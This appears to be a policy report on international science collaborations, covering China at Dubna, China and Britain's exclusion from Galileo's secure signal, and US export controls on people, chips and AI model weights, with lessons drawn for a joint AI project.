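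The Soviet Union paid 47 percent of Dubna's budget, China 20 percent, and the smaller members 1 to 7 percent each. *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976* (Zuoyue Wang, 2010) puts China's share at about 15 million yuan, and *Disciplines transmutation prompted by “Two Bombs and One Satellite” project* (Liu, 2025) puts it at about 20 million a year. Even the lower figure is more than five times what China's main nuclear physics institute, in Beijing, spent in 1957. This was a large sum for a poor country to spend on a laboratory in the Soviet Union.

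### What the Chinese scientists did there

China had sent more than 140 scientists to Dubna by 1965, according to Liu. Chen (2025), in *Tackling crucial scientific and technical research tasks guaranteed by national system*, says more than 130. They did not all serve at once. At the end of 1957, the institute had 104 foreign specialists from all countries, according to *JINR issues results* (2025), an article in the institute's newspaper, *Dubna. Science. Commonwealth. Progress*. The Chinese scientists worked on accelerator design, particle theory, neutron physics and computing.

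The best known of the Chinese scientists at Dubna was Wang Ganchang, who had taken his doctorate in Berlin under Lise Meitner and was nearly 49 when he arrived in April 1956. He helped create a bubble chamber filled with liquid propane, in which charged particles leave trails of tiny bubbles that a camera can record. His group, which included physicists from several countries, placed it at the new accelerator and searched more than 40,000 photographs showing tens of thousands of nuclear interactions. They found the antisigma-minus hyperon, the antimatter counterpart of a heavy, short-lived relative of the proton. JINR's *Remembering Founders* (2022) dates the discovery to 1959, but its *Dedicated to Wang Ganchang’s birthday* (2023) dates it to 1960.

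Qiao and Lu (2022) write in *Communication, Cooperation and Competition Between the USSR and the US* that the particle is still the only new one discovered at Dubna. They quote the Nobel laureate Chen Ning Yang, who called it the accelerator's only work worth praising, and they attribute the poor results partly to a lack of good detectors. Another Chinese scientist, the young theorist Zhou Guangzhao, proved a rule about the weak nuclear force that physicists later used in building the Standard Model of particle physics.

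The Committee of Plenipotentiaries elected Wang Ganchang a vice-director in 1959, which gave China a senior post in keeping with its financial contribution. Wang, China's most prominent scientist, also ran a group on which the institute's reputation partly depended.

### The split reaches the laboratory

The alliance between Moscow and Beijing weakened from the summer of 1958, and by August 1960 the Soviet Union had recalled all its nuclear advisers from China. But it did not expel the Chinese scientists from Dubna. Liu, Wang and Zhemchugov (2021) found in *Chinese Scientists in Dubna (1956-1965)* that political tension hampered their work there after the split and eventually led China to withdraw. Before then, the departure of senior people did the clearest damage.

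In November 1960 Qian Sanqiang came to Dubna for a meeting of the institute. He directed China's Institute of Atomic Energy and was a deputy minister in the ministry responsible for the bomb. According to Liu, he used the visit to tell some of the Chinese scientists that their government had decided to build a bomb, and to describe the technical progress. Zhou Guangzhao, He Zuoxiu and Lü Min asked to go home and join the work. Wang Ganchang, whose term as vice-director was ending, gave up the chance to look for more particles and left on 22 December. His departure left the bubble-chamber group short of leadership.

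Liu describes these scientists as volunteers, in a supplement to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' bulletin that celebrates the weapons programme. They may well have been, since many Chinese physicists of their generation wanted to make their country strong, and Zuoyue Wang argues that the Soviet withdrawal strengthened that wish. But the man who briefed them held power over their careers at home, and a request to leave after such a briefing is hard to distinguish from a recall. Dubna's managers would have seen only a few resignations. They could not have forbidden a member's official to speak to his compatriots, but they could have made sure that each group had a deputy from another country.

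China stayed for another four and a half years. The Committee of Plenipotentiaries met on 7 and 8 June 1965 to discuss research plans for 1966 to 1970 and changes to the institute's organisation. The Chinese representative voted against resolutions and then announced that China would withdraw from 1 July, according to the Wilson Center's *Notice of the Members of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research* (1965), a translated Chinese foreign ministry document. This gave the other members about three weeks to prepare for losing a fifth of the budget.

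### An exit clause that did not settle the bill

The institute's charter required a government to give written notice of withdrawal at least three months before the end of the financial year, and the withdrawal took effect when that year ended. If the institute's financial year followed the Soviet calendar year, China should have remained a paying member until the end of December 1965. The charter also entitled a departing member to compensation for its share of capital spending, which the Finance Committee would set after the final year's accounts were ready.

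On 26 March 1966, ten years to the day after the founding agreement, China's finance ministry asked its Soviet counterpart to return China's contributions to capital investment. The USSR Ministry of Finance (1966) replied in June that the request was out of order because JINR was an international organisation whose own bodies had to decide such matters. It did not say whether China was owed anything. The reply was correct under the charter, but it also suited the USSR, which had the accelerators on its territory and whose Politburo had approved the letter.

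The charter put a departing member at a disadvantage, since the committee would set the payment only after that member had lost its seat. Members of a joint project could instead agree in advance on a formula for valuing each member's share and name an outside arbitrator for disputes. They might also hold some of the money outside the host country. These measures would not stop a government determined to leave, but they would give it a reason to follow the rules when leaving.

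The break hurt both sides. Physicists in China proposed spending the former dues on a proton accelerator at home, but the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, ended the plan. Chinese research in high-energy physics almost stopped, apart from cosmic-ray work at a mountain station in Yunnan. According to JINR, the departures of Albania in 1961 and China in 1965 slowed the rebuilding of the older accelerator at Dubna, which the institute did not finish until the first half of the 1980s. The loss of Chinese money may explain the slow start, but it is unlikely to explain so long a delay.

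### The other channel: direct Soviet aid

Most of the nuclear help that China received from the Soviet Union came under agreements between the two governments, not through Dubna. When Mao Zedong asked for help with a bomb in October 1954, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev refused and offered help with peaceful nuclear energy. Under an agreement of April 1955, the Soviet Union supplied a research reactor and a cyclotron, a type of accelerator, near Beijing, and both were running in 1958. According to Chen, Qian Sanqiang took a group of 39, including 13 students already in the Soviet Union, to study reactors, accelerators and radiochemistry there in the autumn and winter of 1955.

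Soviet help with weapons followed from October 1957, covering uranium enrichment, plutonium reprocessing, warhead design and missiles. Moscow also promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, argue that Khrushchev was rewarding Mao for promptly supporting him after rivals tried to remove him from power that June. In the summer of 1958 China shelled the island of Jinmen, off Taiwan, without consulting Moscow, and Khrushchev began to fear what Mao might do with nuclear weapons. In June 1959 the Soviet Union withheld the model.

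Nine Soviet engineers arrived in Lanzhou, in north-west China, between September 1959 and March 1960 to install a second, larger cyclotron. When Sino-Soviet relations broke down, Moscow ordered them to withdraw and take the technical data with them. Su and Tian (2021), in *Soviet Aid and the Construction of the Lanzhou Cyclotron*, found that most of them put their professional responsibility ahead of this order. Chinese physicists completed the machine in 1963 with the help of technical papers the engineers had left behind, and soon used it in research for the hydrogen bomb. The engineers had sworn no international oath and still answered to Moscow, so the case is good evidence that attachment to a project can weaken a home state's order. It also shows that recalling staff may not bring their knowledge back.

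The distinction between the two channels is slightly unclear. Shen and Xia list an "Eastern Atomic Energy Institute" for training specialists as a form of Soviet support. This is apparently Dubna, since its founders first proposed to call it the Eastern Institute for Nuclear Research. But China paid a fifth of Dubna's costs and helped govern it, and nobody there had a mandate to teach weapon design.

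### Did Dubna help to build the bomb?

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, less than four years after Wang Ganchang left Dubna. Liu and colleagues conclude that the scientists China trained there became a new force in its nuclear industry and boosted its weapons work. This is true of a few important people, but the case that knowledge gained at Dubna helped the weapons work is much weaker.

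An atomic bomb depends on splitting uranium or plutonium nuclei and on conventional explosives that assemble the material fast enough, and the antisigma-minus hyperon has no bearing on either. Qiao and Lu describe particle physics as relatively far from military technology, which is one reason Soviet and American physicists could cooperate in it during the Cold War. The neutron physics and computing that some Chinese scientists studied at Dubna were closer to weapons work. But British scientists had designed parts of a bomb at Los Alamos, and the Chinese at Dubna had done no such work.

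Wang Ganchang took charge of the detonation experiments, which studied how the explosives behave. He was a senior physicist long before he went to Dubna, and China would have had his expertise without it. Much the same is true of others at the top of the programme. Deng Jiaxian, who led the theoretical design, had a doctorate from Purdue University in the United States, and Peng Huanwu, who organised the theoretical work, had studied under Max Born in Edinburgh.

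Zhou Guangzhao is the best case for the claim. When he joined the design group as Deng's deputy, it had calculated one important quantity nine times and still could not match a figure that Soviet advisers had disclosed as part of direct aid to China. Peng asked him to check the work. Using a principle about the most work a physical system can do, Zhou showed that the Soviet figure was wrong, and the design moved forward. Zhou had made his name at Dubna, but he contributed skill in theory, his argument did not come from particle physics, and we cannot know how good he would have been without his years there.

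Staffing figures are another reason not to give Dubna too much credit. According to Chen, China's Institute of Atomic Energy alone supplied 914 scientific and technical staff to the nuclear industry between 1959 and July 1965. The scientists China sent to Dubna would have equalled about 15 percent of that number even if all of them had joined the programme, and many did not.

Working at Dubna may even have kept some Chinese scientists out of their country's bomb program for a time. China set up its weapons institute in July 1958, when Soviet advisers were expected to supply the expertise, and Zhou and Wang Ganchang stayed at Dubna for more than two years after that. Liu writes that experienced Chinese scientists then took the advisers' places. A government can keep specialists in an open joint project and call on them when its own plans change. Its partners would do well to consider what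 work each scientist could do at home next, as well as what secrets the project holds.

The benefit to China's open science is easier to establish. Most of the specialists who developed high-energy physics in China between 1970 and 1990 had gained their experience at Dubna, according to JINR's *Historical and Scientific Seminar by Alexey Zhemchugov* (2022). In August 1972 eighteen physicists, including the Dubna veterans Zhang Wenyu, Zhu Hongyuan and He Zuoxiu, wrote to Premier Zhou Enlai to ask for an institute of their own. Zhou replied within a month that the matter could not wait any longer. The Institute of High Energy Physics opened in February 1973, and construction of its first large accelerator began in 1984.

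### How ties resumed

Wang Ganchang visited Dubna again in 1989, the year the Soviet and Chinese governments ended their quarrel. Zhao Hongwei, later a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, worked in Dubna's nuclear reactions laboratory from 1992 to 1995. In November 2024, JINR (2024) reported an agreement between its theory laboratory and the academy's Institute of Theoretical Physics. *Dubna. Science. Commonwealth. Progress* reported that a joint committee of JINR and China's science ministry held its third meeting in October 2025. CERN also still has an agreement with Dubna.

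The break between China and Dubna lasted about a quarter of a century, twice as long as the one between Britain and the United States, and scientists could not resume working together until their governments had reconciled. Resuming was easy in one respect, because neither side had to trust the other with anything dangerous. Partners in a secret project would have to give each other access to their files as well as their laboratories.

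Personal ties outlasted the quarrel. At a symposium in Beijing in May 2026, Wang Ganchang's daughter and granddaughter gave the institute's archive an album of photographs from his two visits (JINR, 2026). The Dubna delegation gave the family a copy of the 1959 record of his election as vice-director.

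## Reserving a secure core for some members: China and the UK in Galileo

The laboratory at Dubna, which China left in 1965, had no secrets to divide among its members. Galileo, the European Union (EU) satellite navigation project that China joined in 2003, has one signal open to the whole world and another restricted to a small group of governments. China never gained entry to that group. Britain helped build the restricted signal, then lost its place in the group by leaving the EU.

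A navigation satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time. A receiver measures how long signals from at least four satellites took to arrive, then uses those times to calculate its distance from each satellite and its own position. A clock error of a billionth of a second makes a distance wrong by about 30 centimetres. The signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them to make the receiver calculate a false position (spoofing).

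### One system, two signals

Galileo's Open Service is free for anyone, and most recent phones use it. The Public Regulated Service (PRS) is for government-authorised users, such as soldiers, emergency services and power grid operators. Its signals are encrypted, which makes them hard to imitate without the keys, and they use a range of frequencies. Besch (2018) explains in *A hitchhiker's guide to Galileo and Brexit* that PRS should keep working even if an adversary jams all of Galileo's other transmissions.

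The EU owns Galileo, and its executive, the European Commission, manages the programme. The European Space Agency (ESA) buys the satellites on the EU's behalf, but it is a separate organisation whose members include non-EU countries such as Norway and Switzerland. A country can therefore be a full member of ESA but have no say in the EU, which owns the satellites.

The European Union's *Decision No 1104/2011/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) sets strict rules for the encrypted signal, PRS, because one careless user could endanger all the others. Every member state has unlimited access to PRS and decides whether to use it and which of its people and organisations may have a receiver. A state that uses PRS must set up a national authority, which collects the keys from Galileo's security monitoring centre and passes them to the users. Only organisations in member states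 may build receivers or security modules, the parts that handle the encryption, and they need permission from a joint Security Accreditation Board.

A country outside the EU needs two agreements before it can use PRS, one on protecting classified information and one on access to the signal. The second may allow the country to build receivers, but never security modules. The result is a set of access tiers, which a joint AI project might also adopt:

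| Activity | EU member state | Outside country with both agreements | Any other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the open signal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use the encrypted signal | Yes, without limit | Yes, on agreed terms | No |
| Build receivers | Yes, through authorised firms | If the agreement allows it | No |
| Build security modules | Yes, through authorised firms | No | No |
| Help to design the encrypted signal | Yes | No | No |

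The Commission spelled out the bar on design work in 2018, in slides that Horten (2018), in *Galileo*, summarised.

### China promises 200 million euros and pays in five

The EU and China agreed in 2003 to develop Galileo together. The United States objected to sharing technology with both military and civilian uses, according to *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System* (2007). China promised about €200 million. SpaceNews reported in June 2006 that China would spend almost all of this at home, on ground installations for Galileo and on building up its own navigation industry. China and Israel had each paid €5 million for a small stake in the Galileo Joint Undertaking, the Brussels body arranging the system's development. China was also supplying search-and-rescue equipment for the first four test satellites.

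The Joint Undertaking was due to close at the end of 2006, and the Chinese stake would end with it. A new body, the Galileo Supervisory Authority, would own the system and help to oversee PRS. The EU's transport ministers discussed China's role on 9 June, and a European official told SpaceNews that they agreed at least that China could not join the new authority. Other officials expected the EU to refund the two deposits, minus expenses. Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* attributes China's loss of influence partly to security concerns and partly to the collapse of the original plan to finance Galileo with private money.

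Nobody had to expel China, because it held a share in a temporary body and had no promise of a seat in the permanent one. The Europeans had also put Galileo's commercial management and the oversight of its most secret service under one board, so they could not keep outsiders away from the secrets without also excluding them from commercial management. A project that wants to keep a partner it does not fully trust could give the two jobs to separate boards and state in the first agreement which boards the partner may sit on and for how long.

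Several Chinese nationals worked at the Joint Undertaking while their government was planning a rival system. The Joint Undertaking's director, Rainer Grohe, called the rival system "an issue for us" and said he had raised it with Beijing. SpaceNews reported no complaint about the Chinese staff's conduct, but their position was awkward because anything they learned about Galileo's commercial plans would have interested the people designing the rival system.

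### Did exclusion produce BeiDou?

At a later discussion in Brussels, Gongling Sun, who represented a Chinese state space company in Europe, said of Galileo that "we were invited, and then we were uninvited". *Galileo and the Chinese*, an early 2009 commentary in The Space Review, describes China as feeling badly used after paying to join. These accounts can give the impression that Europe created its own competitor by shutting China out.

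The dates do not support this. China launched the first BeiDou satellites in 2000, three years before it joined Galileo, but they served only the region around China, so the claim has to be about the global version, which the Chinese then called Compass in English. China told European governments about its plan for 24 satellites in medium Earth orbit in the spring of 2006. By 15 June it had a contract for 18 to 20 atomic clocks with Temex Neuchâtel Time, the Swiss company that was making Galileo's clocks. That was six days after the EU ministers met, too soon for the order to be a response to the meeting. Temex's chief executive also understood that some 80 Chinese scientists had been working on atomic clocks, the most demanding part of a navigation satellite, for five or six years, which would mean the work began before China joined Galileo.

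China had asked for access to PRS and was already disappointed about it before the ministers met, so the refusal may have hastened its global system. But access would hardly have made BeiDou unnecessary, because an outside country uses PRS on the EU's terms and cannot build the security modules. Europe had begun Galileo to avoid relying on a signal that the American military controlled, and the Chinese armed forces had the same reason not to rely on a European one. Chinese officials told Grohe that Compass was a military system and Galileo a commercial one.

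The exclusion may have had more effect on the quarrel over frequencies. In 2006 China said it would place its own encrypted signal on the frequencies Europe had chosen for PRS, and perhaps on those of the GPS military signal. The signals could coexist in peacetime, but in a conflict an army that jammed the Chinese signal would also jam its own. A 2008 editorial in SpaceNews gave the example of a threat to a dam, in which European officials could not block BeiDou over the area without cutting off their emergency teams' access to PRS.

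Brian Weeden, a former US Air Force officer, saw the overlap as a calculated response to a slight. Several European officials thought China was using it as a threat to win access to PRS. A simpler explanation is that a country with a weaker military gains from such an overlap, regardless of any slight. France had earlier tried the same thing against the United States. It wanted to put PRS on the frequencies of the new GPS military signal, so that American forces could not jam PRS without also jamming their own signal. The Commission dropped the idea after Washington objected.

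Europe failed to change China's mind about frequencies at an international meeting in California in December 2008, when it had little left to offer. It would have had a better chance in 2003, when China still wanted a place in Galileo and the EU could have made an agreement on frequencies a condition of joining. China opened its global BeiDou service in 2020, several years before PRS was ready.

The clocks also show that a project's suppliers can legally help a partner's rival programme. Temex had designed its rubidium clocks itself and could sell a less accurate version to China once the Swiss government had approved the export. ESA had paid for the more precise hydrogen clocks and owned the technology, so Temex needed ESA's permission to sell those. The United States avoided the problem through its export law, which closed off nearly all GPS technology to China. Members of a joint project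 can more easily control where a critical component goes if they own its design.

### Britain helps to build the secure signal

Britain at first did not want the EU to build a navigation system, and it doubted the need for PRS, the system's secure signal. It changed its mind as other countries invested in ways of jamming satellites. In its 2015 defence review it became, by its own account, the first country to declare an interest in using PRS for military purposes.

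According to industry representatives whom Besch cites, the UK paid about 12 percent of Galileo's annual budget from 2003, and British firms received about 15 percent of the contracts by value. That is an industrial return of 1.25 by CERN's formula. Surrey Satellite Technology, a subsidiary of Airbus, built the navigation electronics, and the British arm of the Canadian firm CGI was developing the encryption for PRS. Galileo also had a back-up security monitoring centre at Swanwick, near Southampton, and sensor stations on the Falkland Islands and Ascension Island.

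Britain voted to leave the EU in June 2016, and its exclusion began well before it left. In January 2018 the Commission's secretary-general wrote that British involvement in discussions about PRS after 2019 "could irretrievably compromise the integrity" of the system. The EU also added a clause to new contracts allowing it to cancel them without penalty if the supplier was no longer based in a member state. Other conditions limited some work to EU nationals and EU-based companies. Britain's departure would therefore bar engineers from work that many of them had done for years.

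On 13 June 2018 ESA's members voted to go ahead with buying the next satellites on these terms. Rebecca Evernden of the UK Space Agency told a parliamentary committee that the government had expected British firms to win about a quarter of the remaining contracts, and that this share had probably at least halved since the referendum. Airbus said it would transfer the work to France and Germany. Darren Jones, a member of the committee whose constituents included Airbus staff, said employees would have to move to Toulouse or lose their jobs.

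### Using a signal and being sure of it

The EU offered Britain the same standing as any other non-EU country. Britain could negotiate the use of PRS and perhaps build receivers, but it could not help design the signal or make security modules. In the House of Commons debate *Galileo Programme* on 14 June 2018, the government said this met neither its defence nor its industrial needs.

The UK government had set out its terms three weeks earlier in its *Technical Note*. It accepted that Britain would lose its place on many committees and have no say over most agreements with other outside countries. But it wanted guaranteed, unrestricted use of PRS, access to the technical information needed to check the system, a fair chance at every contract, and the right to make security modules and attend security meetings.

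Nick Ayling, a Ministry of Defence official, explained the reasoning in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). He distinguished access, which lets a country use the PRS signal, from assurance, which means understanding how the signal would perform in every circumstance. Forces that guide missiles by a signal need assurance. It would also help Britain notice a secret change to the signal, which a country with only access could easily miss. Britain also wanted to make its own security modules so that it could raise production quickly in an emergency. For GPS it had to apply to the United States for licences, even though it knew that system very well.

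In reply, Michel Barnier, the EU's chief negotiator, pointed out that Britain as a member had itself agreed to the rules on protecting sensitive information (Casert, 2018, *Brexit in space*). The Commission argued that relying on British firms for the most sensitive parts would make the EU dependent on an outside country and turn Galileo into an EU–UK programme. It also told British officials that no other outside country had asked for so much. The Centre for European Reform's *Moving on after Galileo* adds two less principled reasons. Many in Brussels remembered that Britain had opposed Galileo, and firms elsewhere in the EU stood to gain the British contracts. The French company Thales was trying to buy CGI's encryption expertise in Britain so that it could bid.

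British ministers answered that the rules were never written for a central partner leaving. They resented the suggestion that a leading NATO ally was a security risk, and warned that excluding British firms could delay the programme by up to three years and cost it up to €1 billion. That forecast came from a party to the negotiation and is hard to check. Wall reports in *Europe's Galileo Secure Service Start Slips* that PRS missed a target of the end of 2025, but Brown (2018), in a report for Defence Online, had already given 2026 as the date for full operation.

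The EU's argument about dependence is strong for manufacturing, because a supplier outside the EU's laws could withhold a component or threaten to do so in another dispute. The argument does not apply to a British request to read the designs, because reading creates no dependence. Secrecy is a better objection to that request, but a limited one, since British specialists already knew much of the system. Britain weakened its case by treating checking the system and winning contracts as inseparable, which allowed the EU to reject both because of the contracts. A narrower deal might have let cleared British engineers examine the designs on EU premises without supplying anything, but Britain would have had to give up the industrial benefits, and the Commission would have had to grant one outside country a privilege it refused to the rest.

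### The British system that nobody built

On 30 November 2018, Prime Minister Theresa May announced that Britain would not use Galileo for defence or critical infrastructure, as DW's *Post-Brexit UK won't use EU's Galileo satellites* (2018) reported. According to Brown, the Ministry of Defence and the National Cyber Security Centre had concluded that using the secure signal would be against Britain's interests unless Britain had been fully involved in developing it. Britain would look at building its own system instead.

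Guto Bebb, the defence procurement minister, had told the committee in June that a British constellation would cost £3 billion to £5 billion to build and could be ready by the mid-2020s. The whole UK space budget was then £370 million a year. The government set aside £92 million for an 18-month study, ended it in September 2020 and began looking for cheaper options, including satellites in other orbits, according to the UK government's *Government to explore new ways of delivering 'sat nav' for the UK*. By then it had spent £64 million, according to The New World's *Government wasted £64 million on post-Brexit GPS scheme before it was abandoned*. Janes reported that Parliament's Defence Committee later criticised the lack of a replacement almost four years after the exclusion.

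RNTF's *New UK Space Strategy has lots on Resilient PNT* (2026) reprints the plan that Britain published in September 2026. The plan includes £248 million for a national timing centre, £205 million for research on quantum sensors and navigation, and £71 million for eLoran, a network of radio transmitters on land. Its space element is mostly a link for sending precise time to the transmitters, along with concept studies due by 2030. This may be sensible spending, because interference that blocked GPS might well block a similar British signal. But the plan does not give the armed forces the worldwide coverage that Britain wanted from PRS, which Ayling said in 2018 only satellites could provide.

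Mitchell's *Euspa Reshapes Its Structure For Round-the-clock Government Services* (2026) reports that PRS was close to its first operational stage in July 2026. According to the UK government's *UK involvement in the EU Space Programme*, British phones still use the open signal, but Britain has no access to PRS and its firms cannot bid for Galileo contracts from the UK. In January 2024, however, Britain rejoined Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, whose data are free and open. A University of Leicester policy brief urges talks on rejoining other programmes and offers Norway as a model because Norway accepted the EU's security rules and helps to pay. Norway settled for the access that Britain turned down, and Britain could probably have the same if it stopped insisting on assurance.

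### What an insider loses when it leaves

Britain's exclusion from Galileo did more lasting damage to its position than the McMahon Act did in 1946. The scientists who came home from Los Alamos knew how to design a bomb, and the design still worked six years later. Knowledge of PRS, Galileo's encrypted service, goes out of date much faster because, as Evernden told the committee, engineers must keep updating the software that protects the encryption. Even a perfect receiver is useless without current keys, which the EU controls. The members who run a service can therefore cut off a former partner completely, however much its people once knew.

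The remaining members had relied on British firms for the electronics and encryption, so they moved that work out of the UK. This was easy for Airbus, which had factories in several countries, but not for a small specialist firm with one site. The security monitoring centres are now in France and Spain, according to EUSPA, the EU's space programme agency. A joint project can prepare for a member's departure by owning the designs, training a second supplier in another member state, and placing its back-up sites so that no single exit would remove them all.

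Money caused a dispute over Galileo, as it had at Dubna. In December 2017 Britain and the EU agreed to leave the EU's space assets out of Britain's financial settlement. Britain later argued that it had accepted this only because it expected to keep full access, and that its past contributions should be open to discussion if it did not. The Centre for European Reform saw little chance of the EU agreeing. Galileo, like Dubna's charter, had no formula for refunds. The founding members could have agreed on one in advance, along with what a departing state may go on using and how long its firms and engineers have to finish their contracts.

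## Working under national export controls and sanctions

The EU wrote its own rules about who could work on Galileo's encrypted signal, but joint projects are also subject to their members' national laws. Even if the founders agree to share everything among themselves, one member's law may forbid it, because export controls apply to people as well as goods. An American engineer who shows a foreign colleague a drawing may be breaking the law even if both work for the same project in the same room. The American rules reach furthest, and would probably also apply to an AI project in another country, since it would need American chips.

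### How showing someone a drawing becomes an export

The United States has two main sets of export control rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs one, which covers civilian goods and technology that could also have military uses. The State Department runs the other, which is stricter and covers weapons and related technical data.

Suppose a joint project in California employs Anna Orlova, a fictional physicist. She grew up in Moscow as a Russian citizen, became a British citizen in 2015 and still holds both passports. She is in the US on an ordinary work visa. Her group leader wants to show her the designs for a chip-making machine.

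The group leader must find out whether the civilian regulations cover the designs. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* applies them to everything in the United States, everything of American origin wherever it is, and many foreign products that contain enough controlled American parts or know-how. Whether a covered item needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and who will use it.

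The regulations do not cover information that is already public, in patents or taught in a university's listed courses. They also do not cover the results of fundamental research, meaning work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and have not agreed to restrict for commercial or security reasons. This exemption does not extend to controlled technology used in the research, so Anna could not see the machine's designs merely because she planned to publish her work. A sponsor may check a draft for its own confidential data, but if it can block publication on security grounds, the exemption does not apply until that restriction ends. Once a project decides to keep a result secret, such as its model weights, that result also becomes subject to the controls. CERN fits the exemption well because its convention requires it to publish.

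If the designs are controlled, showing them to Anna or discussing them with her is a deemed export. So is letting her inspect the machine closely enough to learn how it works. The rules cover source code, which programmers write, but not object code, the compiled version that a computer runs.

The group leader must then work out which country has legally received the designs. Under the civilian rules, only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts. BIS gives the example of an Indian who becomes British and keeps both nationalities, and who is treated as British. Under the military rule, *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*, the designs go to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, and every country where they hold permanent residency.

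| Anna's status | Civilian rules: export to | Military rules: export to |
|---|---|---|
| Russian citizen only | Russia | Russia |
| Russian, then also British | Britain | Britain and Russia |
| Russian, then British, gives up Russian passport | Britain | Britain and Russia |
| British, then also Russian | Russia | Britain and Russia |
| US permanent resident or refugee | No export | No export |

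Anna's group leader can therefore show her most of the controlled civilian designs without a licence, because few of them need one for Britain. Military data would need a licence that also covered Russia, and the State Department's policy is to refuse such licences. Giving up her Russian passport would not help, but getting an American green card would. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* lists permanent residents, US citizens, refugees and people with asylum as exempt.

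Prosecutors enforce these rules. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, partly for letting a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with data from an Air Force drone project. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

American law would still apply to the project if it moved to France. If a French laboratory shows controlled American technology to an employee from a third country, this counts as a deemed reexport under the civilian rules, and the laboratory has to obtain any licence needed. It could show Anna any technology that it could lawfully receive itself and that could be exported from the United States to Britain without a licence. A separate exemption covers permanent employees from a group of friendly countries, but only if they hold no other nationality, so Anna, who has a Russian passport, would not qualify.

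### Model weights and the order of June 2026

In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced AI models to the civilian export control list. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, the rule exempted models whose weights were already widely available, and closed models less capable than the best of these, even if their training had passed the threshold of 10^26 operations. It also covered weights produced abroad in data centres that used controlled American chips. Under the rule, a joint project near Geneva might have needed US permission to send its own model to one of its members.

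The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the rule was still in the regulations a year later, as GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) pointed out. BIS repealed it on 19 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal also removed the entry for model weights.

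The control list therefore no longer has an entry for weights, but the government can still control a particular model by letter. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, and Fortune (2026) reported that it covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone that night.

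The government feared that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software flaws for cyberattacks. Anthropic called the weakness narrow. A second letter in late June, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The Commerce Department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and agreed to report malicious activity (The American Bazaar, *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models*, 2026).

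Lawyers doubted that letting someone use a model was an export at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who types a question never receives the weights or the source code, so nothing has been released, but accepts that giving staff direct access to the weights probably does count as a release. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also thinks export law fits weights best, but warns that controlling them could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaws that worried the government. In a joint project, that argument would apply to most of the technical staff.

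The order treated Anna more harshly than the ordinary civilian rules do. According to the Harvard essay, the order cited a provision about military-intelligence users in specified countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners of every nationality. Her British citizenship would not have helped, and a colleague with only a Canadian passport would also have lost access. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of BIS later told Congress that no other agency had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review.

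The rule that repealed the export control on model weights also added one on computing power. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing to organisations based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million units of the government's measure of chip performance, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A joint project that had a Chinese member and trained its models on American chips would probably exceed that threshold.

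### NASA, the weapons laboratories and the F-35 office

Since 2011, NASA's budget legislation has barred the agency from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China, or on hosting official Chinese visitors, without special approval. The restriction does not ban individual Chinese scientists. When NASA's Ames centre turned some away from a 2013 conference on the Kepler space telescope, Frank Wolf, the congressman behind the restriction, said it did not apply to them, and NASA reversed its decision.

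In September 2025 NASA confirmed that it had restricted Chinese nationals' access to its buildings, materials and computer networks, which went further than Wolf had thought necessary. The access limits affected people with valid visas who had been working on NASA projects as contractors or university researchers. The budget restriction still allows projects with several members, because it covers only bilateral cooperation, but a Chinese engineer whom such a project assigned to a NASA site could be denied access to the buildings and network there.

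The Energy Department's national laboratories had more foreign staff and visitors to lose. The Senate Intelligence Committee counted about 40,000 foreign citizens with access to them in fiscal year 2023, more than 8,000 of them from China and Russia. In December 2024 Congress barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public parts of the nuclear weapons laboratories starting in April 2025, unless the Energy Secretary grants a waiver. The ban covers anyone who holds one of these citizenships, even if they have since acquired another. It would keep Anna out of the non-public parts of Los Alamos, although the civilian export rules treat her as British.

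The department reviews foreign visitors to its other laboratories case by case and checks those from countries on a sensitive list more closely. In 2025 it added South Korea, an American ally and ITER member, to the list's lowest category. South Korea's foreign ministry attributed the listing to security lapses at a laboratory. A joint project's staff could therefore face new checks because of an incident that did not involve the project.

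The F-35 fighter programme is the closest of these cases to a joint project. Eight countries joined the United States in paying for its development, and their officers work in the programme office near Washington alongside Americans, who decide what each officer may see. In 2006 Britain, the largest foreign contributor, threatened not to buy the aircraft unless it received the technology to operate and maintain them independently, and it got an agreement that satisfied it. Britain had more leverage than it later had over Galileo, because the Americans wanted its money and its orders.

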